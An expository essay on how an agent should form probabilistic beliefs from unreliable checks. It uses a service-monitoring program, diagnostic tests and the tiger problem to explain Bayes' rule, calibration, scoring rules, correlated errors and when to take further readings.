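# How an agent should form beliefs about its environment from unreliable checks

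## What does it mean to be calibrated about one's surroundings?

An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs about its surroundings, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Agents often cannot observe their surroundings directly. A nurse learns about a patient's heart from a monitor, and a software agent learns from a tool's output whether its last command worked. Both the monitor and the tool are sometimes wrong. How much to trust such readings is an old question in probability theory and in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief. Psychologists have studied how people judge unreliable readings in practice, and AI researchers now study how AI systems do.

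The usual approach expresses an agent's degrees of belief as probabilities. The agent should revise these probabilities correctly when it gets a new reading, and over many cases they should match how often the events occur.

### A program that watches a remote service

Suppose a program depends on a payment service that runs in another company's data centre. The program cannot look inside the service, so once a minute it sends a short request. If no proper answer comes back in time, the program records an alarm, and otherwise it records a quiet reading. The request is a *check*, which here means any observation an agent uses to learn the state of its environment. Three numbers describe the situation:

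- The *base rate* is how often the condition occurs among comparable cases, before the agent reads any check. The service is down in 1% of minutes.
- The *hit rate* is the probability that the check signals the condition when the condition is present. Here it is 90%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the check signals the condition when the condition is absent. Here it is 10%.

In 1,000 typical minutes these rates produce the following counts.

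| | Service failed | Service working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Quiet | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The program's *prior* is the probability it gives to a failure before taking a reading into account, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. With no other evidence, the prior should equal the base rate, 1%. The posterior should be 9 in 108, or 8.3%, after an alarm and 1 in 892, or about 0.1%, after a quiet reading.

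Bayes' rule gives the same answers without a table, most simply in terms of odds. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a reading is the probability of that reading if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For an alarm that is 90% over 10%, or 9. For a quiet reading it is 10% over 90%, or 1/9. The rule is then:

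posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An alarm multiplies the odds by 9, from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, which is 1 to 11, or one chance in twelve. Clinicians use the same rule for diagnostic tests, and Unbound Medicine's *Odds-Likelihood Ratios* calls the odds before and after a test "pretest odds" and "posttest odds". An agent can apply the rule again for each further check, as long as it accounts for what the checks have in common.

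People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. The program's check has a false-alarm rate of 10%, but 99 of its 108 alarms, or 92%, are false. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm *ratio*. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of weather-forecasting specialists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates the difference with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. Of 120 forecasts of rain, 38 were wrong, so the false alarm ratio was 0.32. Those 38 days were among 260 dry days, so the false-alarm rate was 0.15. The gap is much wider when the condition is rare, because most alarms then come from the many cases without it.

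### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard example from weather forecasting: of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30% probability, about 30% should occur in the long run.

Testing calibration requires a log that pairs each forecast with what then happened. The analyst groups similar forecasts, calculates how often the event occurred in each group, and plots that frequency against the forecast. This plot is a *calibration curve*, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram. Suppose a log holds 200 forecasts that put the chance of a service failure at 10%, 100 that put it at 40% and 50 that put it at 80%, and the service had failed in 20, 30 and 45 of those cases. The observed frequencies are then 10%, 30% and 90%. The point for 10% lies on the diagonal,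 where forecast and frequency agree. The point for 40% lies below it because those forecasts were too high, and the point for 80% lies above it because those were too low. According to the Joint Working Group, such diagrams often also show the number of cases in each group, which matters because a point based on six forecasts can land almost anywhere.

The log also has to record what was actually true, which an agent may never learn if it knows its surroundings only through checks. Even weather forecasters score themselves against rain gauges and satellites, which make errors too. The Joint Working Group says that forecasters mostly ignore these errors, and that this is acceptable while they are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. A program that graded its alarms against a second probe of the same quality could not ignore the second probe's errors, because that probe would be wrong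 about as often as the first.

An agent can be calibrated and still know little about its surroundings. Suppose two agents watch the payment service for the same 1,000 minutes. One of them, the *constant agent*, ignores the check and forecasts the base rate every time.

| Constant agent's forecast of failure | Times given | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

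The *alarmist agent* reads the check but mistakes its 90% hit rate for the probability of a failure given an alarm.

| Alarmist agent's forecast of failure | Times given | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 892 | 1 | 0.1% |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding when to switch to a backup. The alarmist agent is far too confident after an alarm, but failure is about 74 times as common in the minutes when its forecast is high as in the rest. *Discrimination* is this ability to separate cases where the condition holds from cases where it does not. A common measure is the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The area is 0.5 for the constant agent, which indicates no skill, and 0.9 for the alarmist agent. Replacing the alarmist agent's 90% forecasts with 8.3%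 would leave the area at 0.9, because the measure depends only on how the forecasts rank the cases.

### The Brier score

A single number that responds to both properties comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between forecast and outcome. In the version now common for yes-or-no events, the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

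Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and squared error has this property. If an agent believes that a failure has probability q but states p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. An agent that rounds its beliefs up to certainty should therefore expect a higher, and therefore worse, score than if it had stated them accurately.

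For the constant agent, ten failures each contribute (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 and 990 working minutes each contribute 0.01² = 0.0001. The total is 9.9, and the average over 1,000 minutes is 0.0099. Almost all of the alarmist agent's score comes from the 99 false alarms, which each contribute 0.9² = 0.81. Its score is 0.0813, about eight times worse than that of the constant agent, which never looks at the check.

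That ranking looks unfair to the alarmist agent until one takes the score apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out the split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + base-rate term

Murphy calls the calibration, discrimination and base-rate terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, respectively. The calibration term is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency across groups of equal forecasts, weighted by group size. It is zero for a calibrated agent. The discrimination term is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, weighted the same way, and larger values are better. The base-rate term is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and it measures how hard the events are to predict, regardless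 of the agent's forecasts. The table adds a *corrected agent*, which applies Bayes' rule to the check's result and so forecasts 8.3% after an alarm and 0.1% after a quiet reading.

| Agent | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.00990 | 0.00990 |
| Alarmist | 0.07203 | 0.00065 | 0.00990 | 0.08128 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.00065 | 0.00990 | 0.00925 |

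The alarmist and corrected agents discriminate equally well, so their scores differ only in the calibration term. Siegert shows that this term is exactly the amount by which an agent's score would improve if it replaced each forecast with the frequency observed for it. Zhu and Ebert note that, for weather models, a statistical correction can always fix reliability (calibration) in principle but cannot improve resolution (discrimination). Here, a two-line lookup table built from the alarmist agent's log could turn its forecasts into the corrected agent's, but no table could produce a warning from a forecast that is 1% every minute.

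When failures are rare, an agent can get a good Brier score without skill. The constant agent's 0.0099 and the corrected agent's 0.0092 are both close to the perfect score of 0, though the constant agent has no skill. The Joint Working Group warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good score this way. For rare failures, it is better to measure how much an agent improves on the constant agent's score. The corrected agent's score is about 7% lower, which is a fair measure of how little one noisy check a minute helps when the base rate is 1%.

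### Expected calibration error

Machine learning research more often reports calibration by itself, as *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst groups the forecasts into bins, which are intervals on the scale from 0 to 1, and calculates the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The constant agent's ECE is 0, and the alarmist agent's is about 0.09, nearly all of it from the 108 forecasts of 90%.

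The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose an agent forecasts a 4% chance of failure on 500 occasions and the service fails in 40 of them (8%), while on another 500 occasions it forecasts 8% and the service fails in 20 (4%). Each forecast is wrong by four percentage points. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 forecasts fall between 0 and 10%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 6%, and the ECE is zero. With fifteen bins, a boundary at 6.7% separates the two sets, and the ECE is 0.04. Errors can easily cancel like this when a condition is rare, because sensible forecasts are then mostly low and fall into the same few bins. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes the usual alternative, which is to put the same number of forecasts in each bin, so that there are more boundaries where the forecasts are concentrated.

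Narrow bins have the opposite fault and can show error where there is none. If ten forecasts of 70% share a bin, the chance that exactly seven come true is about 27%, even when 70% is the right probability for each. Otherwise the bin shows a gap, and because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. They drew samples of 200 forecasts, sorted them into fifteen equal-width bins (the most popular choice at the time) and repeated this a million times. The measured errors were systematically large, although the true error was zero. Bins with equal counts gave estimates closer to the true error, and the best number of bins grew with sample size.

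More recent work has changed the estimator without removing the difficulty. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the inflation to using the same data both to estimate the calibration curve and to measure the distance from it, and proposes an estimator that measures the distance on held-out data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, no estimator can guarantee convergence on the true value from finite samples without some assumption about the data. An ECE quoted without its bins and sample size therefore means rather little, and two ECEs are comparable only if the same procedure produced both.

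### What a good record leaves open

Even a perfect calibration curve describes a collection of forecasts, but an agent has to act on one belief at a time. *The calibration question* (1984) treats calibration as a property of an assessor's whole body of opinion, and calls long-run frequency irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. That is probably too strong. If an agent's 70% forecasts have come true about 70% of the time over a long record, that is some reason to trust its next one. But the record cannot show that the agent used the evidence it had on a given occasion.

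In Dawid's example, a forecaster assumes that events on successive days are independent and forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of events in the n days so far. These forecasts converge to the long-run frequency, so the forecaster will pass the ordinary calibration test in almost any environment. But events can come in runs, as failures of a computer service tend to. Suppose the payment service is down in 1% of minutes, half of all failed minutes are followed by another failed minute, and the provider confirms each failure just after it happens. An agent that always forecasts 1% is calibrated over the whole log, but the true frequency is 50% in the minutes that directly follow a confirmed failure. Because the agent knew which minutes those were, its 1% forecast for each of them was unreasonable.

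Dawid's remedy is to test the forecaster on subsets of days, chosen by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, and to compare the average forecast with the observed frequency in each subset. This standard is much more demanding, and nobody can run every such test on a finite log. An agent can't substitute its own opinion of its calibration for these tests. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns each outcome before the next forecast must be certain of passing them all in the long run, however bad the record to date. He regarded this as an embarrassment for the theory, because real forecasters are seldom well calibrated and would be foolish to feel so sure. To correct its confidence using its track record, an agent needs a method beyond the laws of probability.

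A calibrated agent can also become miscalibrated when the failure rate changes. The corrected agent's forecast of 8.3% after an alarm was right because failures occurred in 1% of minutes. If the same agent uses the same check on a service that is down 20% of the time, 1,000 minutes will include 200 minutes of failure, of which 180 raise an alarm, and 800 working minutes, of which 80 do. Failures therefore occur in 180 of the 260 minutes with an alarm, or 69%, but the agent still forecasts 8.3%. After a quiet reading, failures occur 2.7% of the time, but the agent forecasts 0.1%. The agent's ECE has risen from zero to about 0.18, while its discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, is still 0.9.

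The likelihood ratio does carry over from one service to the other. An agent that stores "an alarm multiplies the odds by 9" and looks up the new base rate can multiply odds of 1 to 4 by 9 to get 9 to 4, which is the correct 69%. An agent that has only learned from experience to answer "8.3%" cannot recover the ratio without knowing the old base rate, because its answer combines the two. Storing the ratio helps only while the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and they may not. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, observes that people's calibration curves vary with subject matter and with the particular circumstances, and checks are no more stable. If the new service is also slower to answer when it is healthy, the false-alarm rate will rise, the ratio will fall below 9, and updating the base rate alone will not correct the forecasts.

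## How far should one noisy check move a belief, and when is another check worth its cost?

Suppose for now that the program watching the payment service is given its check's hit rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (10%), and that neither changes. If it sends several requests within the same minute, it can apply Bayes' rule once for each reading. Every alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by 9, and every reading without an alarm divides them by 9.

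| Alarms in a row | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 98.5% |

The table assumes that the readings are *conditionally independent*, meaning that for a given state of the service, an error in one reading doesn't change the probability of an error in another.

The second alarm is as strong evidence as the first, but it raises the probability of failure by 37 percentage points, while the first raised it by 7. After two alarms, the service is still slightly more likely to be working than not. In 100,000 such minutes there are 1,000 failures, and 810 of them produce two alarms. The other 99,000 minutes produce 990 pairs of false alarms. The order of the readings makes no difference, and an alarm and a quiet reading cancel out.

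The alarmist agent, which forecasts 90% after a single alarm, commits *base-rate neglect*, also called the base-rate fallacy. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, credit the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with identifying it in 1973. The agent in effect assumes that the service is down half the time, in which case an alarm would turn odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, or 90%. The mistake matters less as evidence accumulates. After two alarms the agent forecasts 98.8% when it should forecast 45%, but after four it forecasts 99.98% when it should forecast 98.5%.

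### Two positive tests for a rare trait

The economists Piccione and Rubinstein focus mainly on an error in the opposite direction. They pose this problem. A genetic trait occurs in 1% of newborns, and two conditionally independent tests, A and B, screen for it. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on A and 20% of those who test positive on B. How likely is a newborn who tests positive on both to have the trait?

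The answer is 98.3%. The two percentages in the question are posteriors, so the likelihood ratios have to be worked out first. Test A raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 7 to 3, which is a ratio of 231. Test B raises them from 1 to 99 to 1 to 4, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives about 58 to 1. The same calculation in one line is:

odds after both = (odds after A × odds after B) ÷ prior odds

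When the trait is rare, the prior odds are small, and dividing by a small number gives a large one.

The results that Piccione and Rubinstein call weak signals are weak only in the sense that neither is very convincing alone. Neither is a *weak signal* in the sense of a reading whose likelihood ratio is close to 1. Test B's 20% looks unimpressive because the probability started at 1%. The strength of evidence depends on how far it moves the odds, which the final probability alone does not show.

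The researchers asked students at New York University and the University of East Anglia a version of the question. This version described the trait's frequency only as "a very small proportion" and explained in plain language that the tests were independent. If "very small" means 5% or less, the right answer is at least 91%. Of 93 students, 3% gave an answer that high. About half used one of four simple formulas. The table also applies these formulas to two alarms from the payment service, each of which alone would justify a probability of 8.3%.

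| Way of combining the two results | Newborn | Payment service | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two probabilities | 14% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Average them | 45% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Take the larger | 70% | 8.3% | 14% |
| One minus the product of their complements | 76% | 16% | 4% |
| Bayes' rule | 98.3% | 45% | 3% |

It is clear without arithmetic that a second positive result should raise the probability above 70%, but about four in five students gave 70% or less. Results were similar when the question was about students going on to graduate school, and when the percentages were 80 and 60. The students had no financial incentive to be accurate, and Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim that these shares hold for people in general.

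Another version set the base rate at 20%. A positive result on test B then leaves the probability unchanged, so it carries no information and the right answer is 70%. Only 17% of students gave that answer, and some of them may have just taken the larger number. About a sixth went above 70%, so the students did not consistently underrate combined evidence. Most of them seem to have used methods that ignore the base rate. Such methods give a wrong answer when the trait is rare, and the error can go the other way when the trait is common.

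### Checks that share a cause of error

Both the 98.3% and the 45% depend on the assumption of independence. Suppose that the payment service's second reading is sometimes just a copy of the first, perhaps because a cache returns the stored result. Half the time the program gets a copy, and half the time it gets a fresh reading. If the service has failed and the first reading was an alarm, the probability of a second alarm is

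0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

If the service is working and the first reading was a false alarm, it is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The second alarm's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, compared with 9 for an independent alarm. Together the two alarms multiply the odds by about 15.5, which raises the probability of a failure to 14%. Even a little copying matters. If one reading in ten is a copy, two alarms raise the probability to 30%.

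Checks that don't copy each other can also err together if something else affects them all. Suppose that in 5% of minutes the program's own network link is broken, and every request in that minute goes unanswered whatever the state of the service. When the link works, the readings are independent, with a hit rate of 17/19 and a false-alarm rate of 1/19, which keeps the overall rates at 90% and 10%. This changes what several readings in the same minute mean, but not what a single alarm means.

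| Readings in one minute | Probability of failure if errors are independent | Probability of failure if the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Two alarms | 45% | 13.5% |
| Three alarms | 88% | 12.8% |
| Two alarms and one quiet reading | 8.3% | 24.5% |

An unbroken run of alarms, however long, can now raise the probability of a failure to at most 17%. If the service is working, the chance that every reading is an alarm is still at least 5%, because the link may be broken, so the run's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20. In the last row of the table, the quiet reading is evidence that the service works, but it also proves that the link works, so a broken link can't explain the two alarms. After three alarms, a fourth over the same link would leave the probability of a failure at about 12%, whereas an alarm over a separate network, with the same error rates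 but independent errors, would raise it to 57%.

The same caution applies to the newborns. If every healthy baby who tests positive on A also tests positive on B, perhaps because both tests react to the same harmless protein, then B can't reveal A's false positives, and the probability after two positives is at most 70%. The students who answered 70% would have been right if the tests were fully dependent.

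### When the reading itself is unclear

So far the program has known what each reading was. Suppose instead that a crash has damaged the log entry for the last check, and that from the remaining fragments the program gives a probability of 70% to an alarm and 30% to a quiet reading. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which Delgrande, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors*, compares with ordinary Bayesian updating. Applied to the log entry, *Jeffrey's rule* is:

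new P(failure) = P(failure given alarm) × new P(alarm) + P(failure given quiet) × new P(quiet)

The probability of a failure is 8.33% given an alarm and 0.11% given a quiet reading. With a 70% chance that the entry was an alarm, the overall probability of a failure is 0.0833 × 0.7 + 0.0011 × 0.3, or about 5.9%. If the program had treated the entry as a definite alarm, it would have calculated 8.3%.

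The rule assumes that the fragments are evidence about the service only because they are evidence about the reading. If log entries are more likely to be damaged during a failure, the damage itself is evidence of a failure, and the two conditional probabilities in the formula are no longer correct.

A common objection to Jeffrey's rule is that its result can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose the program examines the entry's timestamp and settles on a 70% probability of an alarm, then examines the error code and settles on 40%. The rule gives a final probability of failure of 3.4%. If the inputs arrive as 40% and then 70%, it gives 5.9%, because the later figure replaces the earlier one. This looks irrational, since the same evidence should support the same conclusion whichever piece the agent examines first.

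The usual reply is that 70% and 40% are the program's overall beliefs after examining the evidence, so they partly reflect what it believed before. Alarms occur in 10.8% of minutes, so a timestamp that moves the program from 10.8% to 70% multiplies the odds of an alarm by about 19. An error code that moves it from 70% to 40% multiplies them by 2/7. If the program applies the same two factors in the opposite order, it goes from 10.8% to 3.3% and still ends at 40%. Moving it to 40% first and then to 70% would require different evidence.

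I find no fault in this reply as mathematics, but it asks more of the agent.

An agent has to separate what each input contributed from what it already believed. If it records only its resulting confidence, it can't separate the two later.

The same distinction applies when an input is repeated. Delgrande points out that Jeffrey's rule changes nothing when the same input arrives twice, since an input that sets a belief to 70% has no effect if the belief is already there. The rule therefore suits an agent that has restated its conclusion. Bayes' rule suits an agent that has taken a fresh reading, because the new reading adds evidence. In Delgrande's example, an agent starts out 50% confident that a light is on and checks with a sensor that is right 80% of the time. One report that the light is on raises its confidence to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

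### When the state changes between readings

Readings taken a minute apart raise another problem, because the service may fail or recover in between. Suppose, as before, that half of all failed minutes are followed by another failed minute. To keep the overall failure rate at 1%, about 0.5% of working minutes must then be followed by a failure. The program can track the service by repeating two steps:

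1. *Predict.* Before the new reading, it works out the probability that the service is down now: 0.5 × (old probability of failure) + 0.005 × (old probability of working).
2. *Update.* It multiplies the odds by 9 after an alarm, or divides them by 9 after a quiet reading.

| Minute | Predicted probability of failure | Reading | Updated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | Alarm | 8.3% |
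| 2 | 4.6% | Alarm | 30% |
| 3 | 16% | Alarm | 62% |
| 4 | 31% | Quiet | 4.8% |

After two alarms a minute apart, the probability that the service is down is only 30%, compared with 45% after two in the same minute, because a failure that caused the first alarm may have ended before the second. If readings stop after the first alarm, the predicted probability falls from 8.3% to 4.6%, then 2.8%, and gradually returns to 1%. Old evidence loses relevance faster when the service changes more quickly. Statisticians call this kind of model a *hidden Markov model* because the state is hidden and its next value depends only on its present one.

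The agent's own actions can also change the state. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque combined the two steps with a formal logic of action called the situation calculus. A situation in this logic is a history of actions. The agent gives a weight to each situation it considers possible, and its degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the total weight on situations where the statement is true. An ordinary action carries each weight forward to the resulting situation. A sensor reading also multiplies each weight by the probability of that reading in that situation, as in Bayes' rule.

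In one example, a robot uses sonar to measure its distance from a wall. It considers distances from 8 to 12 units possible, and the sonar is never wrong by more than 1 unit. A reading of 11 rules out 8 and 9, but the robot still considers a distance other than 11 the most likely, because it strongly favoured that distance beforehand. A second reading of 11 concentrates its beliefs around 11. The robot then moves 2 units towards the wall, subtracts 2 from each distance it considers possible, and gets a reading of 9. This agrees with the earlier readings once the robot allows for its movement, so its beliefs narrow further.

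The logic also separates what an agent knows from what it has good reason to believe. Suppose a sensor can be wrong by up to 2 units, and many readings all fall between 2.8 and 3.1. The agent knows only that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8, and further readings of 3 will not narrow that range, but its degree of belief that the value is close to 3 can keep rising. This requires the readings' errors to be independent, as Bacchus and colleagues assume. A sensor with a constant bias would make the agent increasingly confident of the wrong value.

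The fuller version, *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, adds unreliable movement. A robot that tries to move 0.7 metres may move 0.8, so it becomes less certain of its position with each movement, though sensor readings can reduce that uncertainty. The size of the error can depend on the surroundings. In one example, its standard deviation is 0.5 on an ordinary floor and 2.4 on a slippery one.

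### When to take a precaution

Bacchus and colleagues left open what an agent should do when its program calls for an action if some condition holds, and the agent has only a degree of belief that it holds. Under decision theory, the degree of belief required to act depends on the stakes.

Let C be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Let H be the harm that it avoids if the danger is real, after subtracting the cost of the precaution itself. If the danger has probability p, the precaution saves pH on average and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worth taking when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

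p > C / (C + H)

For the payment service, the precaution is to switch to a backup. The table shows how many independent alarms in one minute would justify the switch.

| Harm avoided ÷ cost | Switch if the probability of failure exceeds | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 1/8 | 88.9% | 4 |

If the harm a precaution avoids is 100 times the harm it does, the threshold is about 1%, so an agent should often take precautions against things it rightly believes are not happening. The base rate of 1% is just over the threshold, so the program should use the backup by default and return to the main service only after a quiet reading, which lowers the probability to 0.1%.

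In a jury example by Piccione and Rubinstein, two jurors start with a 10% probability that the defendant is guilty, and each receives a private signal that is wrong 10% of the time. They value acquitting an innocent defendant eight times as much as convicting a guilty one, so they should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 8/9, or about 88.9%. One signal of guilt raises a juror's probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%, just above the threshold.

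Conviction requires both votes, so a juror's vote matters only if the other juror votes to convict. Each juror can therefore treat the other's vote as a second signal. If both use Bayes' rule and vote according to their signals, they convict 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who average the two signals, or take the larger, stay at 50% and never convict anyone. The small errors in the student survey can make evidence useless for a decision, even when each signal is right 90% of the time.

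### What another check is worth

A further check is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose staying with the main service when it has failed does 10 units of harm, and switching needlessly does 1. After one alarm, the probability of failure is 1/12, so the average harm is 10/12, or 0.83 units, from staying and 11/12, or 0.92 units, from switching. The program should stay, though the difference is small.

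If the agent takes a second independent reading before deciding, it can switch after another alarm and stay otherwise. There is a 9.2% chance that both alarms are false, in which case it loses 1 unit, and a 0.8% chance that the second reading misses a real failure, in which case it loses 10. The average loss falls to 0.175 units, so the reading is worth up to 0.66 units. If the second reading has a 50% chance of copying the first, it is worth only 0.29 units.

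Now suppose the harm avoided only equals the cost, so the threshold is 50%. After one alarm, a second would raise the program's probability to 45%, which is too low to justify switching, so one more reading can't change the decision and is worth nothing by itself. But two more alarms would raise the probability to 88%, which is enough to justify switching, so a pair of further readings is worth about 0.06 units. An agent that considers the value of only the next reading can therefore stop checking too early.

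Sequential analysis studies how to decide, after each reading, whether to take another. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) notes that unlimited data could distinguish any two probability distributions without error, so the practical limit is the cost of data. The standard method comes from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The agent multiplies the likelihood ratios of its readings as they arrive. It stops and accepts one hypothesis when the product reaches an upper threshold, or the other when it falls to a lower threshold.

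The limits control the error rates. Any series of readings that ends at an upper limit of 99 is at least 99 times as probable if the service has failed as if it is working. The chance of wrongly declaring a failure is therefore at most 1/99 of the chance of correctly declaring one. Likewise, with a lower limit of 1/99, the chance of wrongly declaring that the service is working is at most 1/99 of the chance of correctly declaring it.

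The payment service's check reaches these limits when one kind of reading leads the other by three, because a lead of two shifts the odds by a factor of only 9², or 81, while a lead of three shifts them by 9³, or 729. A test that stops there is wrong about 0.14% of the time and takes 3.7 readings on average. A program that fixed the number of readings in advance and followed the majority would need nine to be wrong as rarely. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for any test of this kind, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

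Treating these error rates as posterior probabilities would bring back base-rate neglect. At a base rate of 1%, a failure declared by the test has an 88% probability of being real, because working minutes are so much more common than failed ones. An agent that needs to be 95% sure before it acts must set a higher upper limit.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) use a small example to show how an agent should weigh gathering more information against acting. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door. AI researchers call such a problem a *partially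 observable Markov decision process*, a hidden Markov model with actions and rewards.

Suppose first that the agent has only one move left. If it believes with probability p that a door is safe, opening that door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average, and listening earns −1. Opening is better only when p exceeds 90%. The precaution formula gives the same threshold, 99/(99 + 11) = 90%, because opening the wrong door earns 99 points less than listening and opening the right one earns 11 points more.

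The agent begins with a 50% belief that the tiger is behind a given door, and hearing it there once raises that to 85%. Opening the other door would then earn 8.5 − 15, or −6.5 points on average, so one observation isn't enough to justify opening it. A second sound from the same side raises the odds from 17:3 to 289:9, or 97%, and opening the other door then earns about 6.7 points on average. If the two sounds come from different sides, they cancel, and the agent is back at 50%.

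When the game continues indefinitely and later rewards count for somewhat less, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This rule has the same form as Wald's test. The agent listens 2.7 times per round on average and opens the tiger's door in 3% of rounds.

Two agreeing sounds are enough partly because the agent will play more rounds. In a single round with unlimited listening, waiting for a lead of three would earn 5.2 points on average, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. Over many rounds, the extra listening delays the next reward, so a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per move and a lead of three earns 0.98. How much an agent should check therefore depends on how accurate the check is, how much a mistake would lose, and what else the agent could do with the time.

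Less accurate listening makes the wait much longer. If each sound indicates the correct side 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent needs a lead of five. A lead of four would already make it 92% sure, which is above the threshold for a single move, but listening again is still worthwhile. Reaching five takes about 15 attempts on average.

These results all assume that the agent's hearing errors are independent. If an echo misplaces the tiger in 15% of rounds, and does so every time the agent listens in that round, two agreeing sounds are no better evidence than one. An agent following the rule that is optimal for independent errors would still stop listening after two agreeing sounds, be right in only 85% of rounds, and lose an average of 8.5 points per round.

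## When does a quiet monitor justify believing that all is well?

A quiet reading from the payment service's check is also evidence. It lowers the probability of a failure from 1% to about 0.11%, because a working check would probably have raised an alarm if the service had failed. If the check would have been quiet whether or not the service had failed, its silence would not be evidence.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor is dead, meaning that it stays quiet whatever happens, and that it is no more likely to be dead when the service fails. The probability of a quiet reading is then

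- if the service has failed: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145
- if the service is working: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905

The likelihood ratio is 0.16 instead of 0.11, so one quiet reading lowers the probability of a failure to 0.16%. This is close to the earlier answer, but the gap grows quickly when the program takes several readings in the same minute.

| Quiet readings in a row | Probability of failure, monitor certainly alive | Probability of failure, 5% chance that it is dead |
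|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.0014% | 0.07% |
| 10 | effectively 0 | 0.13% |
| 20 | effectively 0 | 0.30% |
| 50 | effectively 0 | 0.91% |

After the third quiet reading, further quiet readings make a failure *more* probable. A live monitor gives a false alarm on 10% of checks, so a long silence suggests that the monitor is dead. If it is dead, the program has little to go on beyond the base rate of 1%.

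To see how fast the suspicion should grow, assume that the service has been working throughout. A live monitor stays quiet for 20 checks with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and a dead one does so with certainty. Therefore

P(dead after 20 quiet checks) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9²⁰) = 0.05 / 0.165 ≈ 30%

False alarms are a nuisance, but they show that a monitor is working. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, 20 quiet checks would raise the probability of a dead monitor from 5% to only 6%, and it would take about 210 to raise it to 30%. With no false alarms, a working monitor and a dead one would look identical until something went wrong.

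### Test signals

An operator can find out sooner whether a monitor is dead by simulating a failure. A live monitor raises an alarm in 90% of such tests, and a dead one never does. An alarm therefore proves that the monitor was alive during the test. Silence multiplies the odds that it is dead by 10, as much as 22 ordinary quiet checks would. If the monitor has already been silent for 20 checks, one silent test raises the probability that it is dead from 30% to 81%.

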